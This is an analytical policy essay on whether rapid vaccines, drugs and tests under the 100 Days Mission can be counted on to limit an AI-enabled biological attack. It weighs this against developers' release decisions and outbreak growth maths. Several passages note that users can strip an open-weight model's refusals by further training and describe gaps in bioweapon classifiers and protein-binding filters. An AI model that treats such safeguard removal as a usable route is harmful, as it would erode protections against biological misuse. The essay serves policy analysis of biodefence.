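# Can rapid vaccines and treatments be relied on to limit an AI-enabled biological attack?

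## The 100-day goal and the medical response it describes

If someone used an AI model to help start an epidemic, governments would try to limit the harm with vaccines, drugs and tests, some of which would still need to be invented. Could these arrive soon enough, and in large enough quantities, for anyone to rely on them when deciding whether to release such a model?

Some assessors of AI models treat rapid vaccines and treatments as a backstop, a defence relied on to limit harm after prevention has failed. They count this defence as part of societal resilience, which is a society's capacity to withstand a harm and recover from it. They weigh that resilience against a model's marginal risk, the risk the model adds beyond what existing tools and knowledge already allow.

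People who hope for a fast medical response usually have in mind the 100 Days Mission, an international goal of having safe and effective vaccines, treatments and tests ready within 100 days of recognising a pandemic threat. Its founders wrote it in 2021 in response to COVID-19, but a deliberate epidemic would require the same products.

### What vaccines, drugs and antibodies do

"Medical countermeasure" is the collective term for a vaccine, drug, antibody or diagnostic test that doctors use against a biological threat.

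A vaccine prepares the immune system before infection, usually by presenting it with a fragment of the pathogen so that it learns to recognise and attack the real thing. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI), which funds vaccines against epidemic threats and promotes the 100 Days Mission, explains this method in *Developing pandemic-busting vaccines in 100 days*. For the virus that causes COVID-19, the fragment was the spike protein, which the virus uses to enter cells. A vaccine generally does much less for someone who is already ill.

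Drugs mostly help people after infection. Antivirals suppress the virus's ability to copy itself. Other drugs, such as the steroid dexamethasone, calm a dangerous immune reaction without acting on the virus. Dexamethasone cut deaths among severely ill COVID-19 patients, but a drug of this kind can save many lives without doing much to slow the spread.

A monoclonal antibody is a manufactured copy of one antibody, a protein the immune system uses to bind to pathogens. Doctors give it to treat or prevent infection. Protection starts almost at once because the body doesn't have to make the antibody itself, but fades as the body clears the protein.

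Diagnostic tests show who is infected, which informs decisions such as whom to treat and whom to isolate. Isolation is a non-pharmaceutical measure, meaning that it slows spread without drugs or vaccines, as do respirators and cleaner air.

### The links between a first case and a protected person

A new vaccine protects people only after a long series of steps:

1. Detection: doctors or a surveillance system notice unusual cases and raise the alarm.
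2. Sequencing: a laboratory reads the pathogen's genetic code and shares it.
3. Design: scientists choose which part of the pathogen to show the immune system. Many then turn to a platform technology, a reusable vaccine design such as mRNA or a viral vector, and insert the genetic code of the new target.
4. Laboratory tests: researchers check in cells and animals that the candidate provokes an immune response and does no obvious damage.
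5. Human trials: volunteers take the vaccine, a few dozen at first to check safety and dose, and later thousands to see whether it prevents disease. The large trials can shrink if scientists know a correlate of protection, a measurable immune response that predicts whether a vaccinated person is protected.
6. Authorisation: a regulator weighs the evidence. In a crisis it can grant emergency authorisation, which permits use before full approval.
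7. Manufacture: factories produce doses in bulk. A company that starts before the trials have shown whether the product works is doing at-risk manufacturing, and someone has to bear the loss if the product fails.
8. Delivery: the doses travel to clinics, often in freezers, and staff inject them.
9. Immunity: the body takes days or weeks to build its defences, and longer where the vaccine needs a second dose.

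In practice, trials can overlap with manufacture, and regulators can review data as it comes in. CEPI's plan for reaching 100 days goes further by moving much of the work to the years before an outbreak. CEPI counts about 260 known viruses that infect humans, in roughly 25 families. Under the viral family approach, researchers develop vaccines and knowledge for a group of related viruses so that they can respond quickly to a new one. CEPI estimates that covering almost any threat might take as many as 100 prototype vaccines. It also wants trial protocols agreed and volunteers enrolled before there is anything to test.

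Drugs and tests go through similar steps, with some shortcuts. A drug that doctors already prescribe for another illness has a safety record and often an existing supply, so it may need only a trial against the new disease.

### Where the 100 Days Mission came from

CEPI's goal of getting an effective vaccine within 100 days of a pathogen's sequencing grew out of its experience in the first weeks of COVID-19, which its staff recount in Gavi's *Pandemic speed* (2025). On 20 January 2020, Moderna's chief executive, Stéphane Bancel, emailed CEPI to ask for money to make test batches of a vaccine. Richard Hatchett, CEPI's chief executive, replied favourably seven minutes later, and the grant came to just under $1 million. By 23 January, with 581 cases confirmed worldwide, CEPI had funded three vaccine projects. Even so, a vaccine was first authorised for emergency use 326 days after the virus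 was identified.

In February 2021 the British prime minister, whose country held the presidency of the G7 group of rich democracies, asked the group to look for ways to shorten the time from discovery to deployment. On 12 June an independent panel delivered the founding document, the Pandemic Preparedness Partnership's *100 Days Mission to respond to future pandemic threats* (2021). The panel kept CEPI's 100-day target but applied it to treatments and tests as well as vaccines. G7 leaders welcomed the Mission that month at their summit in Carbis Bay and committed to working together on it, according to the G7 Chief Scientific Advisers' *100 Days Mission First Implementation Report* (2021).

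### When the clock starts, and what counts as success

The partnership's 100 days start when the World Health Organization (WHO) declares a public health emergency of international concern, its formal alarm about an outbreak that threatens several countries. CEPI's earlier count started with the publication of the pathogen's genome. For COVID-19, scientists published the genome on 10 January 2020, and WHO declared the emergency 20 days later, on 30 January. The 100 days would have ended on 19 April by CEPI's count and on 9 May by the partnership's. For the same reason, the time to the first authorised vaccine is 326 days in some accounts and 307 days in the partnership's report.

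Twenty days can matter a good deal. If infections double every five days, an outbreak grows sixteenfold in that time. Epidemiologists call those five days the doubling time, and they also describe an outbreak's growth by its reproduction number (R), the average number of people whom one infected person infects. Neither clock includes the weeks in which a disease spreads unnoticed. The partnership acknowledged this and made the whole goal conditional on surveillance good enough to catch a threat early.

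By day 100 the partnership wanted the following to be available, safe, effective and affordable:

- accurate, approved rapid tests that health workers can use beside the patient;
- an initial regimen of treatments, which might include new drugs, old drugs put to a new use, or monoclonal antibodies;
- vaccines "ready to be produced at scale for global deployment".

For vaccines, the goal is a product that has passed its trials and satisfied a strict regulator, with factories prepared to make it. This places day 100 between authorisation and mass manufacture in the nine links above. The world could meet the goal in full before anyone outside a clinical trial had received a dose. The partnership stated that the task would not be finished at that point, and its timeline shows the scale-up for global access as a separate phase after the first 100 days.

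The report's language was looser elsewhere. In the foreword, Patrick Vallance and Melinda French Gates wrote of developing and deploying the products within the first 100 days, and in the opening scenario a better-prepared world deploys COVID-19 vaccines in May 2020. Both passages go further than the formal target. The narrower reading seems right, since it is also the one in official use. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, the small body that tracks progress on the Mission, defines the goal in *Pandemic preparedness slipping just as global risks grow* (2026) as having products developed, approved and "made available for scale-up" by day 100.

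The partnership also did not think the target was equally realistic for every disease. It accepted that some pathogens would need many years of work first, and that much would depend on whether the threat was familiar or a "Disease X", the placeholder name for an illness nobody has yet encountered.

### The American targets for doses

The United States government set dates for the stage that the Mission leaves open. The White House's *American Pandemic Preparedness* (2021), a plan that covered natural outbreaks, laboratory accidents and deliberate attacks, called for the ability to design, test and review a vaccine against any human virus within 100 days. It also called for enough vaccine for the whole American population by day 130 and for the world by day 200. The administration restated most of these goals in a national biodefence strategy, summarised in the White House's *Biden-Harris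 Administration Releases Strategy to Strengthen Health Security and Prepare for Biothreats* (2022).

| Goal | Clock starts when | Vaccine by day 100 | Date for mass supply |
|---|---|---|---|
| CEPI's original target | Scientists sequence the pathogen | Effective vaccine | None |
| 100 Days Mission, 2021 | WHO declares an international emergency | Vaccine ready for production at scale | None |
| US plan, 2021 | Authorities recognise a potential pandemic threat | Vaccine designed, tested and reviewed | US population by day 130, world by day 200 |
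| US strategy, 2022 | Authorities determine that a significant biological incident has occurred | Vaccine developed | US population by day 130, high-risk groups worldwide by day 200 |

In the 2021 document, the goal for the rest of the world was to supply vaccine for everyone by day 200. The 2022 document narrowed this to high-risk populations, as DCAT Value Chain Insights' *President Biden Launches Biodefense & Future Pandemic Preparedness Strategy* reported. The schedule also allows only 30 days between a reviewed vaccine and a dose for every American. That leaves very little time for production, so it practically requires at-risk manufacturing, in which production starts before the review is complete.

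These dates are for making vaccine. The White House plan treated getting it into people as a separate problem. It aimed to eliminate the need for demanding cold storage and to replace some injections with skin patches or nasal sprays, but set no deadline for either. The 2021 plan also set no deadlines for its treatment goals. The 2022 strategy allowed 90 days to show that an existing drug works against the new disease and 180 days to develop a new one. It also called for testing within 12 hours, tens of thousands of tests within a week, and rapid tests within 90 days. Under these targets, an entirely new drug would arrive 80 days after the vaccine, which does not fit well with the common expectation that drugs will limit the harm until a vaccine is ready.

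All of this described a capability that had yet to be built. The administration put the cost of the 2021 plan at $65.3 billion, including $24.2 billion for vaccines, according to DCAT Value Chain Insights' *Biden Administration Outlines $65.3-Bn Pandemic Preparedness Plan*. The 2022 strategy allowed five to ten years to reach its targets, so the earliest target date is 2027.

### The goal's political standing in late 2026

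More governments have endorsed the 100-day goal than in 2021, but their endorsement is not binding. On 12 October 2026 the UN General Assembly adopted a political declaration on pandemic prevention, preparedness and response. Diplomats had planned to approve it by consensus at a High-Level Meeting on 25 September, but the United States and a few other countries objected. The vote was 153 to 3, with Argentina, Israel and the United States against and New Zealand and Paraguay abstaining (Global Issues, *General Assembly adopts pandemic declaration, but not by consensus*, 2026).

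The declaration calls for vaccines, tests and treatments to be available within the first 100 days of a pandemic threat, according to a statement by the Friends of the High-Level Meeting, an alliance of campaigning organisations, in allAfrica's *We Applaud the Adoption of The Political Declaration* (2026). The Friends welcomed the vote but complained that the text contains few measurable or time-bound commitments. An earlier draft, the United Nations' *PPPR Political Declaration Final Text for Silence Procedure* (2026), suggests that the negotiators worded the goal softly. One of its 66 paragraphs mentioned the 100 days, and in it governments undertook to promote investment in regional research and manufacturing "with the aim of" scaling up supply in that time. Negotiators changed the draft before the September meeting, mostly in minor ways, according to Health Policy Watch's *Political Declaration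 on Pandemics is Modified Ahead of UN Meeting*.

The United States, which had set the most detailed targets for doses, voted against the declaration. It objected to the passages on sexual and reproductive health, the references to international health agreements and the repeated use of the word "equity", as Cullinan (2026) reported in *With Only Three 'No' Votes, UN Adopts Political Declaration On Pandemic Preparedness*. Several European Union members voted yes but distanced themselves from the language on technology transfer and on relaxing patent rules in a crisis, both of which affect who can make doses.

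Money is also a weak point. The declaration acknowledges a gap of about $15 billion a year in preparedness funding. In January 2026 the International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat, whose own mandate ends in 2027, reported that investment in research on countermeasures was still falling and that the 100-day target was out of reach in many areas. CEPI (2026) announced $240 million in new pledges in September towards its 2027–2031 strategy, nearly all of it from Norway and the United Kingdom. *Realising the 100 Days Mission* (2026), a joint study by the Brown University Pandemic Center, CEPI and RAND Europe, explores whether defence bodies could become partners too. CEPI's *Theory of Change* (2026), written before the Bundibugyo Ebola outbreak in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, still describes the aim as turning the Mission from an aspiration into a tested framework. As of September,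 no vaccine was licensed for Bundibugyo Ebola, according to CEPI's *New research set to strengthen epidemic intelligence and modelling* (2026).

The World Health Assembly adopted the WHO Pandemic Agreement in 2025, but the agreement cannot open for signature until governments settle an annex on how countries share pathogen samples and genetic data, and what portion of the resulting vaccines and drugs they receive in return. Talks have stalled, and the assembly returns to them in May 2027. The annex directly affects the early steps of the response, and a delay in sharing genetic data holds up every step after it. Bancel recalled that Moderna knew of the new coronavirus before New Year 2020 but could do nothing until it had the sequence.

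## How judgments about AI models count on a fast medical response

Anyone who estimates how much harm an AI model could help cause has to make an assumption, stated or not, about how well the medical response would work. An attack that might have killed a million people would kill far fewer if vaccines and drugs arrived in time, so the same model looks safer to release if the response is expected to be fast than if it is expected to be slow.

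### How much a working response takes off the risk

Expected harm is the chance of an attack multiplied by its severity. The worry about AI is mostly that it could raise the chance. According to Transformer's *How worried should we be about AI biorisk?*, successful biological attacks have been very rare, partly because people who want to commit one seldom have the expertise, and wide access to AI could help them get it. Vaccines and drugs mainly reduce the severity of an attack.

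Write p for the chance of an attack and S for the harm it would do if there were no medical response at all. Suppose the response works with probability q, and that when it works it averts a fraction f of the harm. With probability q, the harm left over is (1 − f)S. With probability 1 − q, it is the whole of S. The average is

q(1 − f)S + (1 − q)S = (1 − qf)S

so expected harm is p × S × (1 − qf).

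A confident assessor might set both q and f at 0.9. Then qf is 0.81, and 19% of the harm remains. If qf is really 0.2, 80% remains, about 4.2 times the assessor's estimate. Suppose a hypothetical attack has a 1% chance of happening each year and would kill a million people without a medical response. The expected toll is 10,000 deaths a year with no response, 1,900 if qf is 0.81, and 8,000 if qf is 0.2.

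The size of the mistake depends heavily on how confident the assessor was:

| Assumed value of q and of f | Harm assumed to remain | Understatement if qf is really 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 75% | 1.1 times |
| 0.7 | 51% | 1.6 times |
| 0.9 | 19% | 4.2 times |
| 0.95 | 10% | 8.2 times |

Being badly wrong about the medical response substantially changes an assessor's conclusion if they treated it as nearly certain to work, but can have little effect if they gave it even odds of working and expected it to avert half the harm.

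The value of qf could be as low as 0.2 even if each step in the response is likely to succeed. Nine steps separate a first case from a protected person. If each had an independent 90% chance of going to plan, all nine would do so only 39% of the time. If a response that went to plan averted half the harm, qf would be about 0.19. The calculation is only illustrative, because real steps don't fail independently, and many run late without failing outright, which lowers f but not q. It shows how someone who finds every step plausible can be much too confident about the whole chain.

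The average also doesn't show how much of the remaining harm comes from complete failure. If q (the chance that the response works) and f (the share of harm it prevents when it works) are both 0.9, an average of 19% of the harm remains. Nine of those percentage points come from cases where the response works but leaves some harm, and ten come from the one case in ten where it fails altogether. A government that mainly fears the worst outcome should care more about q than about the average.

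Leaving the medical response out of the calculation can also mislead an assessor. If qf is 0.2, an assessor who ignores the response overstates the harm by a quarter. If qf is 0.81, the estimate is about five times the true harm, which could lead a government to block a useful model for no good reason. The assessment therefore depends heavily on the values of q and f for the kind of attack a model might make possible, and such an attack may not resemble the average natural outbreak.

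### Two arguments that attack outruns defence

Some writers would rely almost entirely on the response. Tal Feldman, a Yale law student who had worked as an AI engineer in the US government, and Jonathan Feldman, a computer science student at Georgia Tech, call resilience "the only viable defense" in *The U.S. Cannot Prevent Every AI Biothreat—But It Can Outpace Them* (2025).

The Feldmans' argument concerns protein language models, AI systems that generate proteins much as a chatbot generates text. A filter can often recognise a chatbot's dangerous answer from its words, but whether a protein is dangerous depends on how it folds and what it does in the body, and the Feldmans argue that only laboratory work can settle that. Many of these models are already free to download, so restricting access to the commercial ones achieves little. They conclude that the United States must be able to design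 a vaccine or treatment within days of encountering a new pathogen, start manufacturing it within weeks, and get it to the whole country while the outbreak is still manageable.

In *Resilient Biosecurity in the Era of AI-Enabled Bioweapons*, Feldman and Feldman (2025) tested whether three programs that predict protein binding could filter for harmful viral proteins. Binding to a human receptor is one sign that a viral protein could be harmful. Given thirteen pairs of viral proteins and human receptors known to bind, the programs missed four, five and six pairs, although many of the pairs had been in their training data. All three also missed all four variants of a viral protein that earlier laboratory work had shown to bind. This is decent evidence that these programs would make poor filters. But the test was small, and it included only pairs that bind, so it didn't measure false alarms.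 It also provides no evidence about how quickly a treatment would arrive.

The Feldmans concede that designing a cure is harder than designing a threat. A protein meant as a treatment has to bind precisely to its target, not harm the patient and be practical to manufacture in bulk. Most AI-generated candidates fail at least one of these requirements. Public data on viruses are plentiful, but data on toxicity, immune response and results in patients are scattered, privately owned or missing. Most antivirals aren't proteins, so designing them requires other tools, which have their own data gaps.

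A good design would still have to be manufactured, approved and delivered quickly. The Feldmans want a network of standby factories that can switch to emergency production within days, a new fast-track route through the US drug regulator, and full-scale exercises that run from a simulated pathogen to the delivery of a treatment. They say that in 2025 the United States had no standing federal capacity to make large volumes of computer-designed antibodies.

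"Only viable", then, reflects the weakness of prevention more than the strength of the response. In terms of the formula, the Feldmans argue that society can't reduce p very far and that qf is currently low, which together imply a high risk. They present their case as a programme for public spending, and it works as one. It doesn't justify releasing a risky model now, before anyone has built the system they describe.

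In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI developer Anthropic, sets out three lines of defence. AI companies can put guardrails on their models, governments can require openness about risks and later pass targeted laws, and society can build defences against the attacks themselves. This third line includes early detection, air purification, better protective equipment, rapid vaccine development, and treatments or vaccines prepared in advance for the most likely agents. Amodei offers mRNA vaccines as an early example of what is possible, but he thinks attackers have an advantage and writes that expectations of this third line "should be limited".

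Amodei argues that a contagious agent spreads on its own, whereas people have to organise detection, vaccination and treatment across whole populations very quickly. Because the response is rarely quick enough, much of the damage happens before it can take effect. The biologist Kevin Esvelt similarly argues that a deliberately spread virus could outrun even a 100-day vaccine. Amodei accepts that better technology might one day shift the advantage to defence, and he wants AI used to help bring that about. Until then, he considers preventive safeguards the main line of defence.

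The Feldmans point to the difficulty of finding a treatment that works, which mostly limits q, while Amodei points to the difficulty of reaching people in time, which mostly limits f. Better AI could help a lot with finding a treatment but very little with reaching people, because even if a computer designed a vaccine in an afternoon, hundreds of millions of people would still have to be vaccinated.

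Amodei gives no numbers for his argument, and its strength depends on how fast the agent spreads and how much isolation, respirators and cleaner air can slow it. The argument is much weaker for an agent that doesn't pass from person to person. Past attacks provide little evidence either way. Amodei mentions the 2001 anthrax letters and the 1995 nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway, and points out that neither involved a contagious agent.

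He also runs a company that sells access to models with safeguards attached, so he has an interest in safeguards being the main defence. But they also cost Anthropic money, and he puts the classifiers, programs that detect and block answers related to biological weapons, at close to 5% of the cost of running some models. The safeguards also have gaps. Anthropic first deployed models with them in May 2025, but the classifiers did not cover a large body of contractors' chats until April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Such lapses are why people want a medical backstop, but they don't make one more likely to work.

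### Resilience without vaccines

People who recommend resilience often mean something other than medicine. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that the main defences against misuse must be at the points where attackers use a model's output, not in the model itself. A model asked to write a persuasive email has no information about whether it is for marketing or fraud, so spam filters and secure browsers do more good than a model that refuses to write emails. For biology, they argue that the best place for defences is the "procurement and screening stages", where attackers have to buy materials and equipment.

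*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2026, defines resilience in the usual broad way, but the biological measures it proposes do not include vaccines or drugs. It proposes better screening of orders for synthetic DNA and similar products, AI tools that assess how dangerous new compounds are, tracking of hazardous materials, and trusted experts who look for gaps in all of these.

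Each of those measures works before an attack, so it lowers p without changing S. Most criticisms about slow vaccines would therefore not weaken Narayanan and Kapoor's argument, and their case for screening would stand even if the 100 Days Mission failed completely. The weak point in their argument is whether governments will do the work. They describe the record so far as underwhelming and blame, among other things, decades of accumulated procedure in the US federal government. Amodei, who also favours compulsory screening, mentions an MIT study in which 36 of 38 DNA suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of a past pandemic virus. The United States had no federal requirement to screen when he wrote.

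The same gap between definition and example appears in the document that gives resilience its most formal role. In 2026 Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety, and Z.AI, a Chinese developer, published guidance on open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, ask developers to weigh four things:

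- the deployment environment, meaning where and under what controls people will run the model;
- the threat sources, meaning who might misuse it or what else might go wrong;
- the enabling capability, meaning what the model could help someone to do once they had stripped out its safeguards;
- societal resilience, in the sense used so far.

The first three determine how much risk a release creates, and the fourth determines how much risk society "can safely absorb". A release becomes unacceptable when the risk it creates exceeds that amount, so a model that is acceptable in a well-defended society could be unacceptable in a fragile one.

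For biology, Tse and colleagues fill this budget with "enhanced biosecurity measures", and their example is a legal duty on suppliers to check DNA orders. They don't mention vaccines, drugs or stockpiles in the passage. A DNA check does not help a society withstand or recover from an epidemic that has already begun, so a medical response would fit the framework's own definition better.

Tse and colleagues recommend a single overall judgment across the four dimensions instead of a separate test for each, and they attach no figures to resilience. Their method therefore allows a developer who believes that vaccines would arrive in 100 days to enlarge the budget and pass a model that would otherwise fail. Doing so would go against the spirit of the document, which is generally cautious and asks developers to set the danger threshold lower for open-weight models than for closed ones.

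Treating resilience as a budget raises two further problems. First, every developer draws on the same budget. If ten companies each decide that society can absorb the risk of their model, each may be right about its own model while the combined risk is more than society can absorb. Tse and colleagues do warn that small increases in risk across successive releases can add up. Second, they write of the resilience of "the receiving society", but people can download an open-weight model almost anywhere and epidemics cross borders, so the relevant defences may be those of the least prepared country.

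The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review, lists stockpiled medical countermeasures among its examples of resilience, and Google DeepMind discussed the broader idea of societal readiness in 2025. A stockpile is much more reliable than a vaccine that hasn't been invented, because the product exists and people can inspect it. However, it helps only against the threats it was stocked for.

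### Stated reliance and silent assumption

Leading developers rarely seem to say in writing that a model is safe enough to release partly because a vaccine would limit the damage from an attack. Their published rules mostly concern the model and the controls around it.

In *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, METR, a group that evaluates AI models, compared the safety policies of twelve developers. The first element they share is a set of capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a model would pose severe risk and so require new protections. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also starts from capability levels. Helen King, a vice president at the company, said in Axios' *Google bets that AI can stop bioweapons* (2026) that a model reaching a critical level would not be launched if Google lacked appropriate mitigations. She said Google's models had not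 reached that level as of July. Anthropic's arrangements appear similar. Its February 2026 risk report groups its mitigations for chemical and biological weapons under headings such as real-time classifiers, offline monitoring, access controls, a bug bounty, threat intelligence and the security of the model's weights, none of which refers to medicine.

When developers do mention vaccines and drugs, it is usually in plans for the future. OpenAI's *Biodefense in the Intelligence Age* (2026) makes faster medical countermeasures one of five areas of work. The plan gives trusted laboratories and agencies access to the company's biology models, and it acknowledges that progress depends on laboratories, factories and clinics as well as software. It says preparedness also requires non-medical measures, including respiratory protection and clean air. The plan does not lower OpenAI's estimate of any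 model's risk because of products that don't exist yet.

OpenAI comes closer to counting on the medical response in one passage, where it says it wants evaluations to cover "both sides of the ledger", meaning how models add to misuse risk and how expert use of them improves defence. If the company ever let the defensive benefits offset the misuse risk when deciding on a release, it would be explicitly relying on the medical response. It also sets a sensible condition, that measurements should separate promising demonstrations from validated progress.

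The OpenAI Foundation, which funds work on what it calls AI resilience, describes similar aims. Zaremba, in *Resilience in the age of AI*, compares the task to fire safety, which grew out of fire-resistant materials, hydrants, fire brigades and building codes. The foundation's programme on biological threats includes medical countermeasures, protective equipment and indoor air cleaning, but gives priority to defences that work against any pathogen. Vaccines fit that priority less well than respirators do, because a vaccine generally has to match its target. The fire comparison is also worrying, as Zaremba acknowledges, because fire resilience took millennia to develop and electrical safety took decades, and AI is moving much faster than either did.

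In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) proposed a framework for governments that combines legal duties on developers with public investment in societal resilience against biological and cyber attacks. In *Our approach to bioresilience* (2026), Google DeepMind and its sister firm Isomorphic Labs present AI as a way to make society more resilient to outbreaks. At an event in April 2026, speakers from OpenAI stressed that the gains from AI will last only if society invests in resilience, including biosecurity defences. These statements suggest that these companies all think resilience still needs to be built, which is hard to reconcile with any assumption that it is strong enough to rely on today.

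An assessor can still assume a fast medical response without stating it, most likely when estimating severity. Deciding whether a capability would cause "severe" harm requires some idea of how many people an attack would kill, and past epidemics are the obvious guide. But their death tolls already reflect the medical response of the time. The COVID-19 toll, for example, would have been higher without vaccines, dexamethasone and intensive care. An assessor who uses such a figure for S has already lowered the estimate to account for medical response without writing down q or f, and one who then subtracts something for resilience has counted that response twice.

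A company that lists only classifiers as safeguards to lower p may still assume a generous medical response when it judges S. Outsiders can check whether the classifiers work, as The Next Web's report on the gap in Anthropic's coverage shows, but they can't check an assumption that nobody has written down. An assessor could largely fix this with little effort by giving the expected harm twice, once with no medical response and once with stated values of q and f.

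### When AI helps both sides

Supporters of wide access reply that releasing capable models also improves the medical response. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that AI often strengthens defenders, and that restricting models could leave defenders without tools while determined attackers train their own. If so, a release raises both p and qf, and the assessor has to compare the two.

The formula shows how much more harm the response must avert to offset a higher chance of a successful attack. Suppose the response currently averts 20% of the harm, leaving 80%. If a model doubled the chance of a successful attack, the remaining share would have to fall to 40% to keep expected harm the same, so the response would have to avert 60%, three times as much as before. If the model tripled the chance, the response would have to avert about 73%. Amodei reported that Anthropic's measurements in mid-2025 suggested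 models might already have been "doubling or tripling the likelihood of success" in several relevant areas. That figure describes help with parts of the task from models without safeguards, so it overstates what a model with working safeguards would add.

Attackers can use a model's help from the day of release, but help for defenders has to pass through laboratories, trials, regulators and factories before it protects anyone. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published in mid-2026, Amodei wrote that a new drug typically takes seven to eight years to get through the American and European regulators. Approval under emergency rules is much faster. He suggests that reforming approvals "may help with biodefense", but only in passing, in an essay that also calls for governments to have the power to block unsafe models.

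Defenders can also get the tools without a general release, which weakens the argument that defence justifies one. OpenAI gives vetted institutions access to its strongest biology models and can narrow or revoke that access. According to Axios, Google is doing something similar with researchers, governments and biosecurity groups, and treats these restricted releases as low-risk. Most of the people who would design a vaccine work in institutions that could apply for such access. Laboratories in poorer countries may find it harder to get, so open models do benefit them.

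Narayanan and Kapoor would answer that restrictions delay the spread of dangerous capabilities only briefly, because open-weight models are only months behind the best closed ones. They conclude that governments should use those months to build resilience. A few months is about as long as the 100 Days Mission's whole timetable, but that timetable depends on factories and trial networks that take much longer to build. The argument that dangerous capabilities will spread anyway may be right, but that would not improve the medical response by the time they do.

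### Models that nobody can recall

A company that runs a model on its own servers can correct a mistaken estimate. If it had assumed that vaccines would arrive quickly, and a natural outbreak then showed that they arrive slowly, it could tighten its filters, limit access or withdraw the model, perhaps within days.

A developer that has published a model's weights can do none of this. Tse and colleagues call open-weight releases "one-directional" because a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot take back weights it has already released. The safeguards inside the model offer limited protection, because users can often remove its trained refusals with a few steps of further training, and one skilled group can share the altered version with everyone else. The Bipartisan Commission on Biodefense's *An Update to the Apollo Program for Biodefense* (2026) argues that even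 hardened guardrails are not sufficient for the same reason. Amodei proposes that governments should be able to block or reverse the release of an unsafe model, but only the power to block a release would be of much use for open-weight models.

The made-up numbers from earlier illustrate this. The confident assessor expected 1,900 deaths a year, and the true figure was 8,000, an excess of 6,100. If the whole risk came from a single closed model and its developer noticed the mistake after a year, the excess would stop there. With an open model, it would continue each year until defences improved, reaching 61,000 deaths over ten years. In practice, a model's own contribution would shrink as newer models overtook it and its abilities became easy to find elsewhere, but the original mistake would still add to the expected deaths well after someone discovered it.

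Resilience can also decline after a release. The framework compares a model's risk with society's resilience at the time of release, but the weights stay in circulation for years. The International Pandemic Preparedness Secretariat reported that funding for countermeasure research was falling in early 2026. A pandemic can also use up stockpiles and exhaust health workers. A judgment that was correct at release could therefore be wrong two years later, when the developer could do nothing about it.

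Tse and colleagues consider what should happen when a developer realises after release that an open-weight model belongs in their most dangerous category. Because nobody can undo the release, they say mitigation must shift to "ecosystem-level responses". For a biological threat, that means surveillance, DNA screening, protective equipment, vaccines and drugs. If the developer misjudged the model because it overrated the medical response, the fallback plan relies on that same response.

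Several recommended precautions take effect before a medical response would be needed. Developers can remove hazardous material from the training data, which lasts better than safeguards added afterwards, although a user can still supply the missing information. Developers can also release a model in stages. Z.AI had vetted security partners test its GLM-5.3 model first, then opened wider access through its own service, and released the weights last. Developers can learn a lot about a model from a staged release, but almost nothing about how fast a vaccine would arrive, because no stage tests the medical response.

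Releasing the weights of a model well below the frontier is not necessarily reckless, because the model adds little to what people can already do. If p barely changes, an error in 1 − qf barely matters. The timing problem applies to a model that would noticeably raise the chance of an attack and whose developer is counting on medicine to contain the result. A developer that keeps such a model closed can release it, watch how the world's defences perform and adjust, whereas one that releases the weights needs the evidence about q and f before anyone downloads them.

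## The speed of an outbreak against a 100-day clock

The harm a vaccine or treatment can prevent depends heavily on how many people have already caught the disease when the first doses arrive. If the disease spreads from person to person, that number keeps doubling, so a vaccine that takes 100 days could arrive early in one outbreak and far too late in another.

### How far infections multiply in 100 days

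Suppose that I₀ people have caught a disease by day 0 and that the total doubles every T days. After T days it stands at 2 × I₀, after 2T days at 4 × I₀, and after n doublings at 2ⁿ × I₀. Since t days contain t/T doublings, the total on day t is

I(t) = I₀ · 2^(t/T)

Because T sits in the exponent, modest differences in doubling time become enormous after 100 days.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 100 days | Infections multiply by |
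|---|---|---|
| 3 days | 33.3 | about 10 billion |
| 5 days | 20 | about 1 million |
| 7 days | 14.3 | about 20,000 |
| 14 days | 7.1 | about 140 |

The ten-billion figure is only theoretical, since it exceeds the number of people in the world. Real epidemics slow well before that because an infected person can only infect people who are still susceptible. If a share s of the population is susceptible, each case produces about R × s new ones instead of R. New infections stop growing once s falls to 1/R. With R at 3, that happens when two thirds of the population have had the disease and become immune. The people infected at the peak still infect others, and in the simplest models the wave ends only after about 94% of the population have caught the disease.

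Outbreaks can also slow earlier because governments close schools, the weather changes, or people avoid each other when their neighbours fall ill. *COVID-19 pandemic dynamics in South Africa and epidemiological characteristics of three variants* reports that the Omicron wave in Gauteng, the South African province around Johannesburg, peaked only two to three weeks after marked growth began. Its model suggests that summer weather and slightly lower mobility may have helped slow the wave. The model puts the share infected at about 44%, but with a range of 19% to 75%.

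A vaccine can do little about an epidemic wave that slows because most people have already had the disease. Take a hypothetical country of 60 million people with 1,000 infections on day 0. If infections kept doubling every three days, the whole population would be infected by day 48, so a real wave would probably be over long before day 100. With a doubling time of seven days, about 20 million people would have caught the disease by day 100, and a vaccine could still protect most of the country. With a doubling time of fourteen days, about 141,000 people would have caught it by then, or one in 425.

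### The head start before day 0

The number of infections on day 0 also matters. A hundredfold increase in I₀ puts an outbreak 6.6 doublings ahead, because 2^6.6 ≈ 100. With a doubling time of three days, that is a head start of 20 days, so a vaccine that arrives on day 100 does only as much good as one that arrives on day 120 of the smaller outbreak. With a doubling time of fourteen days, the head start is 93 days, nearly the whole timetable, although a slow outbreak leaves more time to spare.

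A deliberate epidemic might begin in several places at once, which this calculation treats as a larger I₀. Ten equal starting points instead of one would put the epidemic 3.3 doublings ahead, or ten days if infections double every three days.

Slow detection has the same effect. If a disease spreads unnoticed for d days before the clock starts, I₀ is 2^(d/T) times larger than with immediate detection. Three weeks of unnoticed spread multiply infections by 128 at a doubling time of three days, and by 8 at seven days. Detecting the outbreak a day earlier therefore reduces infections as much as developing the vaccine a day faster.

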